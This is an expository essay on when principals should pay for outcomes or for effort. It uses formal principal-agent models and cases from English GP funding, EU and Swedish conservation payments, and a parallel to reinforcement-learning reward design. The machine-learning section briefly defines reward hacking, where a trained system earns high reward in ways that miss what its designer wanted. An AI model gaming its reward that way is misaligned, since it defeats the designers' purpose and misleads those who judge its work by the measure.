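# Paying for Outcomes or Paying for Effort: Output-Based and Input-Based Incentives in Principal-Agent Theory and in Machine Learning

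## Principals, agents and what a contract can pay for

A health service that pays a clinic to care for people with diabetes can base the payment on what the doctors do, such as carrying out the recommended blood tests and foot exams, or on the patients' health outcomes. Economists call the first an input-based incentive and the second an output-based incentive. They have studied this choice since the 1970s in principal-agent theory, which deals with delegated work. Engineers who train machine-learning systems with rewards now make a similar choice.

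The health service here is the principal, the party that delegates the work and sets the pay, and the doctors are the agent, who do the work and respond to the pay. Input pay depends on an input measure, which is close to what the agent does, such as hours worked, steps followed or materials used. Output pay depends on an output measure, which is close to what the principal values, such as sales for a shop or health for a clinic.

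England uses both at once. Its Quality and Outcomes Framework awards general practices points that convert into money, and NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists what earns them. A practice can gain up to 10 points for giving its diabetic patients eight checks a year, among them a foot examination, a cholesterol test and two kidney tests. It can gain up to 17 points for patients whose HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose levels over the preceding 8 to 12 weeks, is no higher than 58 mmol/mol. On both indicators the points start once 35% of the eligible patients qualify, and they reach their maximum at 75%:

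points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

A practice at 55% on both would therefore earn 5 points for the checks and 8.5 for blood sugar. Between the thresholds, each additional percentage point of patients adds 0.25 points for the checks and 0.425 for blood sugar. Economists call these slopes the incentive strength, or piece rate, meaning how much pay changes when the measure changes by one unit. Outside the thresholds, the slope is zero. For example, points for the first measles, mumps and rubella vaccination start at 86% coverage, so a practice that climbed from 50% to 60% used to earn nothing for it. Since April 2026, a second calculation, based on improvement, gives such a practice 5 points.

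### A scale from input to output

Whether a measure counts as an input or an output depends on what it is compared with. The English framework offers 20 points for prescribing statins or another cholesterol-lowering drug to patients with heart disease and some related conditions, and 44 points for getting the cholesterol of a similar group down to a target level. The cholesterol reading is an output compared with the prescription, but it looks like an input compared with the heart attack that the drug is meant to prevent. No indicator in the framework pays for avoided heart attacks. NHS England calls a controlled blood pressure an "intermediate outcome", a term that also suits the cholesterol reading.

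The same ambiguity arises in companies. Accounting profit is an output measure compared with a manager's hours at the desk or success in keeping to a budget, but it is closer to an input measure compared with the share price. The manager's own decisions determine this year's profit fairly directly, while the share price also responds to interest rates and to what investors expect of the next decade. "Input" and "output" are therefore relative terms. A measure nearer the output end is usually closer to what the principal wants, but it is also affected by more things besides the agent's work. For example, whether patients take their pills depends on their own decisions as well as on the doctor's prescribing.

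Even at the far end of the scale, the principal is paying for a measure, which differs from the payoff, the thing the principal values. The health service wants people with diabetes to live longer and better. HbA1c is a proxy for that, and a poor one in some patients. NHS England warns that one universal target may lead to over-treatment, especially of older people with type 2 diabetes and people living with frailty, so it uses a looser ceiling of 75 mmol/mol for patients with moderate or severe frailty. Without that adjustment, a practice could earn points by lowering a frail patient's reading while making the patient worse off.

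The simplest models leave this difference out, because they base pay on the money the principal receives. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) drops that assumption and shows that pay based on something other than the principal's objective will not in general produce the first-best result, the one the parties would reach if the principal could specify the right action and enforce it. This holds even for an agent who does not mind risk. The gap between the actions that raise a measure and the actions that raise the principal's payoff is called distortion.

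### What the principal can see and enforce

Good doctoring is hard to pay for directly, mostly because nobody outside the consulting room can see it. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard, which arises when an agent makes a choice that matters to the principal but that the principal cannot observe. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) counts a doctor treating a patient among the standard cases, along with a lawyer serving a client and a chief executive serving a board. Economists call the hidden choice "effort" in their models, though Holmström cautions against taking the word literally. For a doctor, it might mean attention, or the patience to ask a second question.

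Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, requires a variable to be "observable and verifiable" before pay can depend on it, where verifiable means that the parties can write an enforceable contract on it. Such a variable is usually called contractible. A senior partner may know which colleague listens to patients and still be unable to prove it in court. The English framework shows how narrow the set of contractible variables can be in practice. For most indicators, NHS England automatically extracts anonymised data from the practices' record systems using a standard set of clinical codes, and it does not count codes that a practice has made up for itself. The body that commissions the care may also inspect a sample of patient records. A foot examination is contractible under such a system because the record contains a code and a date for it, but these don't show how carefully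 it was done.

Most people are risk-averse, so they prefer £80,000 for certain to a coin toss between £50,000 and £110,000, although the average is the same. A health service that deals with many practices can treat good and bad luck as roughly cancelling out. The standard model therefore assumes that the agent is risk-averse and the principal is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent to risk.

With these pieces one can write the problem down. Let e be the agent's effort and x the outcome, which in the simplest version is e + ε, with ε for noise, the variation that the agent does not control. The contract pays s(x) when the outcome is x. The agent gets satisfaction u from money and bears a cost c(e) for effort. The principal wants the largest possible expected value of x − s(x), but two constraints limit what she can offer. The participation constraint requires that the agent prefer the contract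 to refusing it:

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U

where E stands for the expected value given the effort chosen, and U is what the agent could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires that the effort the principal has in mind be the one that serves the agent best under the contract:

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′), whatever other effort e′ the agent might choose

Participation in the English scheme is voluntary, according to *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), a guide from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union. The guide also records that NHS England imposed the changes for 2026/27 after the union's committee for general practitioners in England had rejected that year's contract offer. The principal therefore set the terms alone, but a practice that finds them too poor can stay out. Whenever an agent can refuse, the principal must make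 the offer good enough to accept, so, as Holmström points out, she ends up bearing the cost of any extra effort or risk the contract puts on the agent.

### When the choice is trivial

If the principal can observe effort for free and knows which effort is best, little is left to decide, as an invented example shows. A doctor can spend e hours a week following up diabetic patients. Each hour is worth £120 to the health service, and e hours cost the doctor the equivalent of 2e² pounds, so each hour is harder than the one before. The doctor could earn £1,000 a week elsewhere, net of the cost of effort.

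The gain to be shared, 120e − 2e², is largest at 30 hours. The health service offers £2,800 for 30 logged hours and nothing for fewer. The doctor's effort costs £1,800, which leaves exactly the £1,000 available elsewhere, so the participation constraint holds. The doctor would lose the pay by working less and earn nothing extra by working more, so the incentive constraint holds too. The work is worth £3,600 to the service, which keeps £800. A thirty-first hour would require £122 in extra pay but be worth only £120 to the service.

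The doctor's pay in this contract does not depend on patients' blood sugar. If it did, the doctor would still work 30 hours at best, and would carry a risk that the health service could carry more cheaply. Pure input pay is therefore the better choice here. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022), a review of this literature, shows more generally that the first-best contract has constant pay if the agent dislikes risk and the principal does not.

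If the service can no longer observe the doctor's hours but still pays a flat £2,800, the doctor in the model does no follow-up and keeps the money. Real doctors have consciences, and Holmström allows for this by assuming only that service becomes a burden to the agent beyond some base level. Even so, the flat payment fails the incentive constraint, so the principal has to base pay on results.

Hidden effort alone does not make that hard. If results followed effort exactly, the service could infer the hours from the results and pay as before. If results were noisy but the doctor did not mind risk, the service could give the doctor the whole value of the work in return for a fixed fee of £800 a week. The doctor would then be the residual claimant, the party that keeps what is left after fixed payments and so bears gains and losses. As a result, the doctor would choose to work 30 hours without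 being told to. Holmström lists both cases among those in which the first best can still be achieved. Both also assume that results measure what the principal values.

The choice between input pay and output pay matters in three situations that differ from these easy cases. The most studied is when outcomes are noisy and the agent is risk-averse. Patients' blood sugar depends on diet, other illnesses and which patients happen to live near the clinic. Output pay makes the doctor's income depend on this luck, so a risk-averse doctor will accept it only for higher average pay. The extra pay, called the risk premium, is a reason to pay for inputs instead.

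When the agent knows more than the principal, however, the case for paying for outcomes is stronger. A guideline fits the typical patient, but a doctor who has treated someone for twenty years may know that this patient needs something else. Economists call this specific knowledge, meaning what the agent knows about which actions work and cannot easily tell the principal. Paying the doctor to follow the guideline gives them no reason to use that knowledge. *Specific knowledge and performance measurement* (Raith, 2008) models this conflict formally, and *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) studies it among maternity-care providers in India.

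Some work shows up in neither input nor output measures. Calming a frightened patient, for example, earns no points and takes time from work that does. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the harder such competing activities are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable ones, to the point where a fixed wage can be the best contract. In such cases, it may be better to tie less pay to either kind of measure.

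### Rewards in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system has a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In a language model that solves mathematics problems, the policy is the network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the full record of states and actions. Over many attempts, the training program scores the trajectories and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

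An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A shaped reward adds terms for progress or for a particular way of working, such as a bonus for reaching a subgoal or a deduction for excessive length. A process reward is given for individual steps, which a person or another model usually judges. If the fourth line of a six-line solution is false but the answer is right by luck, the outcome reward is still the full 1. A shaped reward with a length penalty might be 0.9, and a process reward would mark down the fourth line and give credit for the sound ones.

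The resemblance to the clinic goes beyond terminology. An engineer cannot write down the right action for every state the system may reach, just as a health service cannot write down the right treatment for every patient. Both instead reward a measure and leave the agent to choose how to act. Both have also seen measures rise for the wrong reasons. Holmström recalls that managers at the bank Wells Fargo met their sales goals by opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The corresponding term in machine learning is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that does not serve what the designer wanted. Economists have spent half a century working out when to pay for results and when to pay for steps, using formal models and trials in clinics and elsewhere. People who design rewards for machines would like to know how much of that work they can use.

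## Why noisy outcomes make output pay costly

A principal who pays a risk-averse agent for output has to weigh the risk premium against the extra effort the incentive brings. Economists usually model this tradeoff by assuming that pay rises linearly with measured output.

### The linear model

In the model, the measure is again x = e + ε, where the noise ε has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance s². Each unit of effort is worth one unit of money to the principal. Pay is a + bx, where a is a salary and b is a piece rate. Effort costs the agent ce²/2, so a larger c makes effort burdensome faster.

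The agent's dislike of risk enters through a number r, called absolute risk aversion. Under the preferences that the model assumes, an agent values a normally distributed income at its average minus r/2 times its variance. The piece rate multiplies the noise by b on its way into the agent's pay, so the variance of pay is b²s². The contract is therefore worth this much to the agent:

a + be − ce²/2 − rb²s²/2

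The last term is the risk premium. Effort appears only in be − ce²/2, which is largest at e = b/c, so a stronger incentive brings more effort. The principal keeps e − a − be on average. In the sum of the two amounts, a and be cancel, because they only move money from one party to the other. What remains is the surplus that the parties have to share:

surplus = e − ce²/2 − rb²s²/2 = b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s²/2

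The principal wants this to be as large as possible, since she can lower the salary until the agent only just accepts. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best incentive strength:

b = 1/(1 + rcs²)

At that b, the surplus equals b/(2c). The piece rate falls when the measure is noisier, when the agent dislikes risk more, or when c is larger. Holmström interprets 1/c, the extra effort from one more unit of incentive, as the agent's responsiveness. The best b stays above zero however noisy the measure is. For a very small incentive, the benefit is proportional to b and the risk premium to b², so the premium is tiny compared with the benefit.

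Linear pay needs some defence, because the principal could in theory choose any shape of contract. The economist James Mirrlees found that, when noise is normally distributed, she can get as close as she likes to the ideal result with a flat wage and a severe penalty for outcomes below some very low cutoff. Such bad outcomes are far less likely when the agent works than when he shirks, so an agent who works has little to fear. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. In 1987 he and Paul Milgrom modelled an agent who watches results come in and adjusts his effort, and they found that linear pay is the best contract in that model. A salesperson with a monthly target, for example, will hold sales back for next month once the target is met or out of reach, whereas a constant commission makes every sale worth the same whenever it happens.

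### Two measures compared

To put numbers into the formula, let one unit of money be £100,000 a year, with c = 1 and r = 2. The agent would then be equally happy with the earlier coin toss between £50,000 and £110,000 or a guaranteed £71,500 or so.

Suppose the output measure has a variance of 0.5, which means that luck typically moves it by about £70,000 a year in either direction. The best incentive strength is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent supplies 0.5 units of effort, worth £50,000. Of this, £12,500 compensates the agent for the effort and another £12,500 is the risk premium, which leaves a surplus of £25,000, or 0.25. If the principal instead made the agent the residual claimant, with b = 1, effort would double and be worth £100,000. But compensation for effort and the risk premium would each rise to £50,000, reducing the surplus to zero.

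Now suppose the principal can use an input measure, such as a supervisor's record of the work, with a variance of only 0.05. The best incentive strength rises to 0.91 and the surplus rises to about 0.45. The risk premium falls to roughly £4,000, even though the agent works almost twice as hard.

With perfect observation of effort, the surplus would be 0.5, compared with 0.25 under output pay. The difference, £25,000 a year, is the most that any way of monitoring effort can be worth here. The supervisor's record is worth about £20,500 a year, so the health service should buy it if it costs less. This calculation assumes that the principal knows which work is worth recording.

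### Which measures belong in the contract

The principal does not have to choose one measure and discard the other. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when a second measure y improves a contract that already uses x. It does so if and only if y carries information about the agent's action beyond what x carries. This result is known as the informativeness principle. In symbols, y is useless when the joint probability of the two measures splits as follows:

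f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

The second factor does not contain e. Once x is known, y has the same distribution whether the agent worked or not.

Holmström uses burglary insurance as an illustration. A householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not, in his example, how much the burglars take. Once the insurer knows a break-in happened, the size of the loss therefore gives it no further information about the precautions. The best policy charges the householder a fixed deductible for a break-in and covers the rest of the loss.

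Holmström proved in 1979 that a measure that costs nothing to collect and use will not do more harm than good to a risk-averse agent, however noisy it is. A small enough weight on y improves incentives while adding almost no risk, which is similar to the reason for keeping b above zero. He writes that even "the most casual supervision" can benefit both parties.

Both of the measures above therefore belong in the contract, and the remaining question is how much weight each should have. If their errors are independent, the best single estimate of effort weights each measure by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The output measure has a precision of 2 and the input measure a precision of 20. The output thus gets 2/22, or about 9%, of the weight and the input gets 91%. The same weights are best for pay, because, as Holmström notes, a statistic that captures all the information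 about effort is also all that the contract needs. The combined measure has a variance of 1/22, which gives the third row here:

| What pay depends on | Variance | Best b | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output measure | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Input measure | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.041 | 0.455 |
| Both, weighted by precision | 0.045 | 0.92 | 0.038 | 0.458 |
| Effort itself | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |

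In the combined contract, the agent earns about 83p for each extra pound on the input measure and 8p for each extra pound on the output measure. Adding the output to a contract that already uses the input raises the surplus by less than £400 a year. The principle guarantees a positive gain, but a health service that spends £1,000 a year collecting the output figures for this purpose would do better without them.

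As the error in the input measure shrinks to zero, so does the weight on output. When effort is fully verified, pay need not depend on output, as in the earlier contract for logged hours and in Autor's *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk* (2003), lecture notes from MIT. In this model, pay therefore depends on output only because output is evidence about effort, regardless of the principal's own stake in it.

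A measure can also be informative even if the agent has no effect on it. Suppose the output measure has a variance of 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the weather, and a nearby station records the weather. If the principal subtracts the effect of the weather before she calculates pay, the remaining variance is 0.1, the best b rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.42. This achieves most of what the supervisor's record would, without anyone having to watch the agent. Comparing the agent with others who faced the same conditions works the same way. Holmström gives the example of farm workers, who should not be held responsible when a natural disaster destroys the crop.

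He also points out that monitoring can be occasional. The principal can investigate only after a bad outcome, or at random, as English commissioners may do when they inspect a sample of patient records. If the check is exact and the penalty severe enough, even a very small chance of inspection will keep the agent honest, but severe penalties are often unavailable.

### When pay has a floor

So far, noise has been costly only because the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent, since the fixed fee described earlier already solves the problem. That argument no longer holds if the agent cannot pay the fee or bear the losses, a limit economists call limited liability. It can come from a legal minimum wage, as Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016) note in *Moral Hazard*, or from the agent's lack of savings. Sappington,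 in *Limited Liability Contracts*, showed that a cap on penalties changes the principal's best contract even when the agent is risk-neutral.

In an invented example, a conservation trust wants a farmer to protect a nest, which would cost the farmer £1,000 in time and lost grazing. The birds have a 75% chance of raising chicks if the farmer protects the nest and a 50% chance otherwise. Because protecting it raises the chance of success by only 25 percentage points, the farmer will do so only if success pays at least £4,000 more than failure.

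Without a floor on pay, the trust could pay £2,000 for success and charge £2,000 for failure. A careful farmer would receive £1,000 on average, exactly the cost of the care. If pay cannot fall below zero, the trust has to offer £4,000 for success and nothing for failure, which gives a careful farmer £3,000 on average. That is £2,000 more than the care costs, an excess economists call a rent. The trust pays it because half of all neglected nests succeed anyway and it cannot charge the farmer when a nest fails.

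The rent also makes the trust give up on work that is worth doing. Care is worth its cost whenever a successful nest is worth more than £4,000, but the trust gains by paying for success only if a successful nest is worth more than £12,000. Between those values, the trust does better to pay nothing and accept the 50% chance of success.

A good input measure removes most of the rent. Suppose that an inspector passes a site with a probability of 95% if the farmer has taken care and 5% otherwise. A bonus of about £1,110 for passing is then enough, and the trust pays an average of £1,056. It would be worth hiring the inspector for anything up to about £1,940 per nest. Nobody in this example dislikes risk, yet the noisier measure is still the more expensive one to pay on. (Risk aversion plays no part in the training of a machine-learning policy either, though noise has costs of its own there.)

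### Farmers paid for wildlife or for land management

White and Hanley (2016), in *Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?*, report that most farm-environment policy in the European Union pays for management actions, which officials can observe more easily than results. Environmental results depend on many things the landowner does not control, so paying for them is often riskier for the landowner. Results may also cost the regulator more to measure. *Assessing result-based interventions*, EU CAP Network guidance linked to the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, also notes that farmers paid by results run a higher risk of not being paid.

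White and Hanley also describe a case where it is worth including the result in the contract when one input is hidden. In their model, the area of land set aside and the farmer's effort together determine the conservation result, with no noise. A regulator who can see the land and the result can work out the effort, so a contract based on land and result does as well as one that specifies effort directly.

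Several schemes mix the two kinds of pay. In *Making results-based payments work across Europe*, Prager, Moran and colleagues describe how England added a minimum management contract to its main results-based scheme after farmers pointed out that they might receive nothing. The contract puts a floor under farmers' income but still leaves some reward for success. Ireland combines payment by results with money for specific actions that should improve a farm's later score. This money helps with the cost of inputs, so it may suit farmers who could not pay for the work in advance.

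Sweden has gone further towards output pay. Wolverines and lynx prey on the reindeer that the indigenous Sami people herd in the north, and Zabel and Holm-Muller (2008) found in a survey that herders were losing nearly 20% of their animals to carnivores each year. The state pays Sami villages according to the number of carnivore reproductions certified on their land. If it paid for each dead reindeer instead, it would insure the herders against their losses but give them no reason to want predators nearby.

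A 2015 study concluded that the payments had encouraged herders to protect breeding females and had helped wolverines recover, according to *Crisis for Sweden's celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, SLU, 2026). *The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments* (Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson, 2026) reassessed the scheme in Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county, and found that the recovery there had reversed. Payments had not kept up with the herders' rising costs, a changing climate had made the monitoring methods unreliable, and herders had lost trust in the system.

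The unreliable monitoring is noise in the model's sense. If inspectors miss a litter, the village still loses reindeer to the wolverines but gets no payment for them. In the linear model, noisier counts call for a lower piece rate and a higher fixed payment. The model leaves out trust, however, and the Norrbotten evidence does not show how much of the decline came from noise and how much from payments that were too low.

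### Do noisier jobs have weaker incentives?

If the risk premium limits incentives, contracts in noisier settings should have lower piece rates. Researchers typically test this by checking whether executives own a smaller fraction of the firm when its returns are more volatile. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected the tests of this prediction, and most did not support it. Of 11 studies of executives, three found significantly weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found significantly stronger ones, and five found no significant relationship.

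The results for farming and retailing were worse for the theory. All three studies of sharecroppers, who rent land in return for a share of the crop, found that they kept a larger share where yields or profits varied more. In retailing, a franchisee's income depends heavily on the outlet's profit, while the manager of a company-owned store has much weaker performance pay. Three of five studies found that companies were more likely to franchise in riskier settings, and the other two found no relationship. Prendergast considers the sharecropping and franchising studies together to be strong evidence against the predicted trade-off. Seven other studies, on subjects from natural gas contracts to gold mining in California, showed no clear pattern.

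Allen and Lueck (1999), in *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, reached a similar conclusion with much more detailed data. They examined more than 4,000 individual farming contracts in North America and found that risk aversion did not explain the choice of contract. Models with risk-neutral parties, several kinds of hidden behaviour and costly enforcement explained it somewhat better.

These results are only indirect evidence against the model, because the formula describes how incentive strength varies with noise for the same agent in the same job. Across jobs, the agents may differ too, since people who tolerate risk may choose risky work. An agent with r = 0.5 who faces a variance of 1 should have an incentive strength of 0.67, which is higher than the 0.5 for an agent with r = 2 and a variance of 0.5. Noisier jobs can also have stronger incentives if effort matters more in volatile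 businesses. If each unit of effort produces v units of output, the best strength becomes 1/(1 + rcs²/v²), and doubling both v and the variance raises it from 0.5 to 0.67. In both cases, a researcher who cannot observe r or v would see stronger incentives alongside more noise, even though every contract followed the formula.

One study in Prendergast's review tries to account for how people sort into jobs. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini looked at farmers' wealth, assuming that richer farmers can bear more risk. After they adjusted for which farmers ended up with which contracts, wealthier farmers were more likely to rent land outright, and so to carry all the risk themselves. This matches the risk-sharing theory's prediction and suggests that some of the contrary findings may come from sorting.

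Later tests on executives have not settled the question. *Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, a study of new- and old-economy firms, still lists research on both sides, including a mixed result from 2005. Albuquerque, Albuquerque and colleagues found that US chief executives with riskier pay packages earn more, as the model predicts, but that this risk premium is at most 12% of their total pay. It is split about evenly between cash bonuses, stock grants and option grants. They infer that chief executives are not very risk-averse and doubt that the standard model can explain executive pay. When risk aversion r is small, noise has much less effect on the best incentive strength.

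Chief executives are rich, and a Sami herder or a family doctor probably has a higher risk aversion, r. For people like them, the risk premium could still be a good reason to pay for inputs. But a small premium might explain only why noise doesn't weaken incentives, not why sharecroppers and franchisees so often have stronger incentives where risk is higher. Sorting may account for part of that pattern. Prendergast proposes that in uncertain settings firms leave more decisions to the agent and pay for results because they don't know which actions to ask for.

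## When the agent knows better than the principal what to do

Prendergast illustrates his proposal with a construction company that runs projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most decisions there, monitors what the project manager does and pays a salary with a small bonus. The company has little experience of Armenia and cannot tell from a distance what would make a project there profitable, so it leaves most decisions to the local manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit. The linear model predicts the opposite pattern of pay, because the company can measure a manager's performance more precisely in Canada.

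The linear model treats all uncertainty as noise that the manager cannot affect. But much of what the company doesn't know about Armenia is which actions pay off, and a manager there can learn this and act on it.

### Choosing among tasks

In Prendergast's model, the agent works on one of n tasks. Output is p + e, where p is the return of the chosen task and e is effort. The agent sees the return of every task before choosing, while the principal knows only how the returns are distributed. The principal and agent are both risk-neutral, so the result doesn't depend on a risk premium. Observing effort costs the principal m_e, and measuring output costs a higher amount, m_y. Prendergast intends m_y to include any loss that output pay causes, such as losses from manipulation.

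These assumptions alone give no reason to pay for output. If the agent did not care which task he worked on, the principal could pay him just enough to compensate him for his effort and ask him to pick the best task. He would have no reason to refuse, and she would save the difference between m_y and m_e. Prendergast therefore assumes that one task gives the agent a small extra benefit B, and that the principal does not know which one. An agent who earns the same for effort on any task will work on this favourite, however small B is.

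Under input pay, the principal therefore assigns the task that looks best to her and pays for effort on that task only. Under output pay, she lets the agent choose the task and pays him the full value of each extra unit of output. Because B is small, the agent picks the task with the highest return. Both contracts lead the agent to exert the same, ideal amount of effort, whose value minus its cost is V.

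Suppose there are two tasks, each with a normally distributed return that has mean zero and standard deviation σ. (The symbol s² still stands for the variance of noise.) The tasks look identical to the principal, so under input pay she may as well let the agent do his favourite. Its return is zero on average and the agent enjoys B. Under output pay, he takes the better of the two. The better return equals the average of the two returns plus half the gap between them. The average has mean zero and the gap has mean 2σ/√π, so the better return is worth σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. It belongs to his favourite task only half of the time, which reduces the expected private benefit to B/2. The two contracts are worth:

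input pay: V + B − m_e

output pay: V + σ/√π + B/2 − m_y

Output pay is therefore better if

σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2

If measuring output costs 0.3 more than observing effort, and B is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the threshold for σ is 0.62. Measuring output is worth the extra expense only when σ is above this threshold, because the better task is then usually so much better that the principal would lose a lot if the agent worked on the wrong one.

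With three tasks, the threshold falls to 0.43 because the best of three returns averages 0.85σ. With ten tasks, it falls to 0.25. Prendergast uses the number of tasks to measure complexity and concludes that complex jobs should have output pay more often. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask analysis suggests the reverse, because complex jobs also contain more work that no measure records. Both arguments can be right, since Prendergast's concerns the benefits of output pay and Holmström and Milgrom's concerns its drawbacks.

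Often the principal has a reasonable guess about which task is best. Suppose one task is worth 1 more than the other on average, and each return is equally likely to fall anywhere within x of its average. The principal can assign the task that looks better, so free choice helps only when the other one turns out to be worth more. Prendergast's formula for this case gives an average gain from free choice of zero if x is 0.5 or less, 0.04 if x is 1, 0.28 if x is 2 and 0.58 if x is 3. If output still costs 0.3 more to measure, the principal should assign the task when x is 2 and let the agent choose when x is 3. With more than two tasks and moderate uncertainty, she can also rule out the least promising task, let the agent choose among the rest and still pay for effort.

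The agent might tell the principal what he knows. Prendergast allows for this in a case with three tasks, where the agent can at least rule out a task that neither of them wants. That makes input pay more attractive, but output pay is still better once uncertainty is high enough. Shared preferences also make input pay more attractive, as when a doctor most enjoys the work that helps patients most. If the agent's favourite task is the best one half of the time and random otherwise, the level of uncertainty above which output pay is better roughly doubles.

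Prendergast also looked for evidence of the mechanism itself. All eight studies he lists found that companies were more likely to franchise outlets that are hard to supervise, for example because they are far from headquarters or in thinly populated areas. This fits the idea that companies pay for output when inputs are expensive to monitor, but it does not test the role of uncertainty. A 1971 study by C. H. Hanumantha Rao of farmers in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, bears more directly on uncertainty. Tobacco yields there were much more uncertain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers more often paid a fixed rent and so bore all the risk. Rao explained this by the decisions each crop required. Land suited to rice was usually unsuitable for other crops, so rice farmers could do little when prices changed, while tobacco farmers had more opportunities to respond. This explanation matches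 Prendergast's model, but another possibility is that farmers who tolerate risk were more likely to choose tobacco.

### When uncertainty makes the measure easier to manipulate

The model also assumes that output measures are no less reliable in uncertain settings. Prendergast points out that a project manager can doctor the accounts to keep a failing project alive. If this is equally easy in Canada and Armenia, it raises the threshold for output pay but leaves the pattern unchanged. If unfamiliar accounting methods make it easier in Armenia, output pay becomes less useful where the manager's decisions matter most. Similarly, a surgeon whose pay depends on patients' death rates may avoid risky cases. Colleagues will probably notice this with appendectomies, which follow well-known guidelines, but may miss it with an experimental operation.

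To model this, Prendergast borrows from Baker's work on distorted measures. The measure records effort multiplied by a factor that varies around 1, and only the agent knows the factor. He works harder when the measure overstates his effort than when it understates it, whatever the true value of the work. As the variance of this factor increases, the best piece rate falls and the agent's effort is worth less.

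Prendergast then lets the variance of the factor grow with σ². Suppose it equals 10σ², effort costs e²/2 and B is negligible. Before monitoring costs, input pay is worth 0.50 at every σ, while output pay is worth 0.50 when σ is zero and 0.42 when σ is 0.4. If observing effort costs 0.05 more than measuring output, the principal should pay for output when σ is zero and for effort when σ is 0.4, which reverses the earlier rule. In this example, output pay is better again when σ is 0.8, where it is worth 0.52, because manipulation can waste no more than the value of effort, while the value of choosing the right task keeps growing with σ.

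Prendergast concludes that output pay should increase with uncertainty only where good output measures exist, as in sharecropping and franchising, but not in exploratory surgery. Chief executives' pay shows no clear pattern, and he suggests this may be because boards constrain them so little that the amount of delegation hardly varies.

### Paying for effort and output together

In Prendergast's model, the principal pays for either effort or output. Raith's model lets her pay for both and includes income risk. Raith finds that the best contract generally combines the two, because paying for input limits the agent's risk and paying for output makes the agent use his specific knowledge.

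Nanba (2020), in *The Weak Relationship Between Uncertainty and Incentives in Linear Contracts*, works out a simple version in which the principal can verify effort exactly. The agent divides his effort between two activities. A unit of effort produces M + σ in one of them and M − σ in the other. The agent learns which is which after signing the contract but cannot tell the principal. With r, s² and c as in the linear model, and the effort cost applied to each activity separately, the best piece rates are:

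on output: b = 2σ²/(2σ² + rcs²)

on effort: M(1 − b)

The rate on output rises with the value of the agent's knowledge (σ²) and falls with noise and risk aversion. It is above zero whenever the agent knows anything useful, even though the principal has a perfect record of effort.

In an invented example, a doctor can adjust diabetic patients' medication or coach them on diet. One option produces 1.5 per unit of effort and the other 0.5, but only the doctor knows which works better for the current patients. As in the earlier comparison of measures, c is 1, r is 2, the noise variance is 0.5 and one unit of money is £100,000 a year.

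| What pay depends on | Rate on output | Rate on effort | Effort on the better activity | Effort on the other | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Output only | 0.71 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.893 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 1.083 |
| Principal also knows which activity is better | – | – | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.250 |

A doctor on pure effort pay divides their time equally between the two activities, since both earn the same. Pure output pay shifts the doctor towards the better activity but carries a risk premium of about £25,500, and does worse overall than effort pay. The mixed contract reduces the premium to about £5,600. It raises the surplus by about £8,300 compared with pure effort pay, a third of what the doctor's knowledge could be worth if the principal had it too.

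Measuring effort exactly does not make output pay unnecessary here. The principal can see that the doctor spent 1.17 units on medication and 0.83 on diet, but she does not know whether medication should have received the larger share. Good results are evidence that it should have. The informativeness principle would give output no weight because effort is measured exactly, but it was designed for a principal who knows which action she wants and needs evidence that the agent took it. The principle still applies if the agent's action is redefined as the rule that turns what he knows into what he does, because output carries information about that rule.

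A supervisor's overall judgement has the same limit. It can cover things that no record contains, but the supervisor can reward a good decision only if she recognises it. If she knows less about the patients than the doctor does, she may mark down a sensible departure from the guideline. The agent must also be able to use the freedom to decide. Mohanan and colleagues tested in India whether skilled providers benefit more from output contracts.

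In the table, the doctor supplies two units of effort in total under both effort pay and the mixed contract. Nanba proves that, in his model, total effort under the best contract does not depend on noise, risk aversion or the value of the agent's knowledge. When output becomes noisier, the principal pays less for output and more for effort, and the effects on total effort cancel out. A researcher who sees only bonuses and shares would conclude that incentives had weakened, although the agent was working as hard as before. As support, Nanba cites a study of car-dealership managers, which found that firms respond to a noisy performance measure by adding less noisy ones. The exact cancellation depends on linear pay and perfectly verified effort, so in real contracts the effects will cancel only roughly.

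### Who keeps the output

In both models above, the agent knows more than the principal about the work. Agents may also know more about themselves, such as how able they are, and this often favours input pay. In that case, it matters who the residual claimant is.

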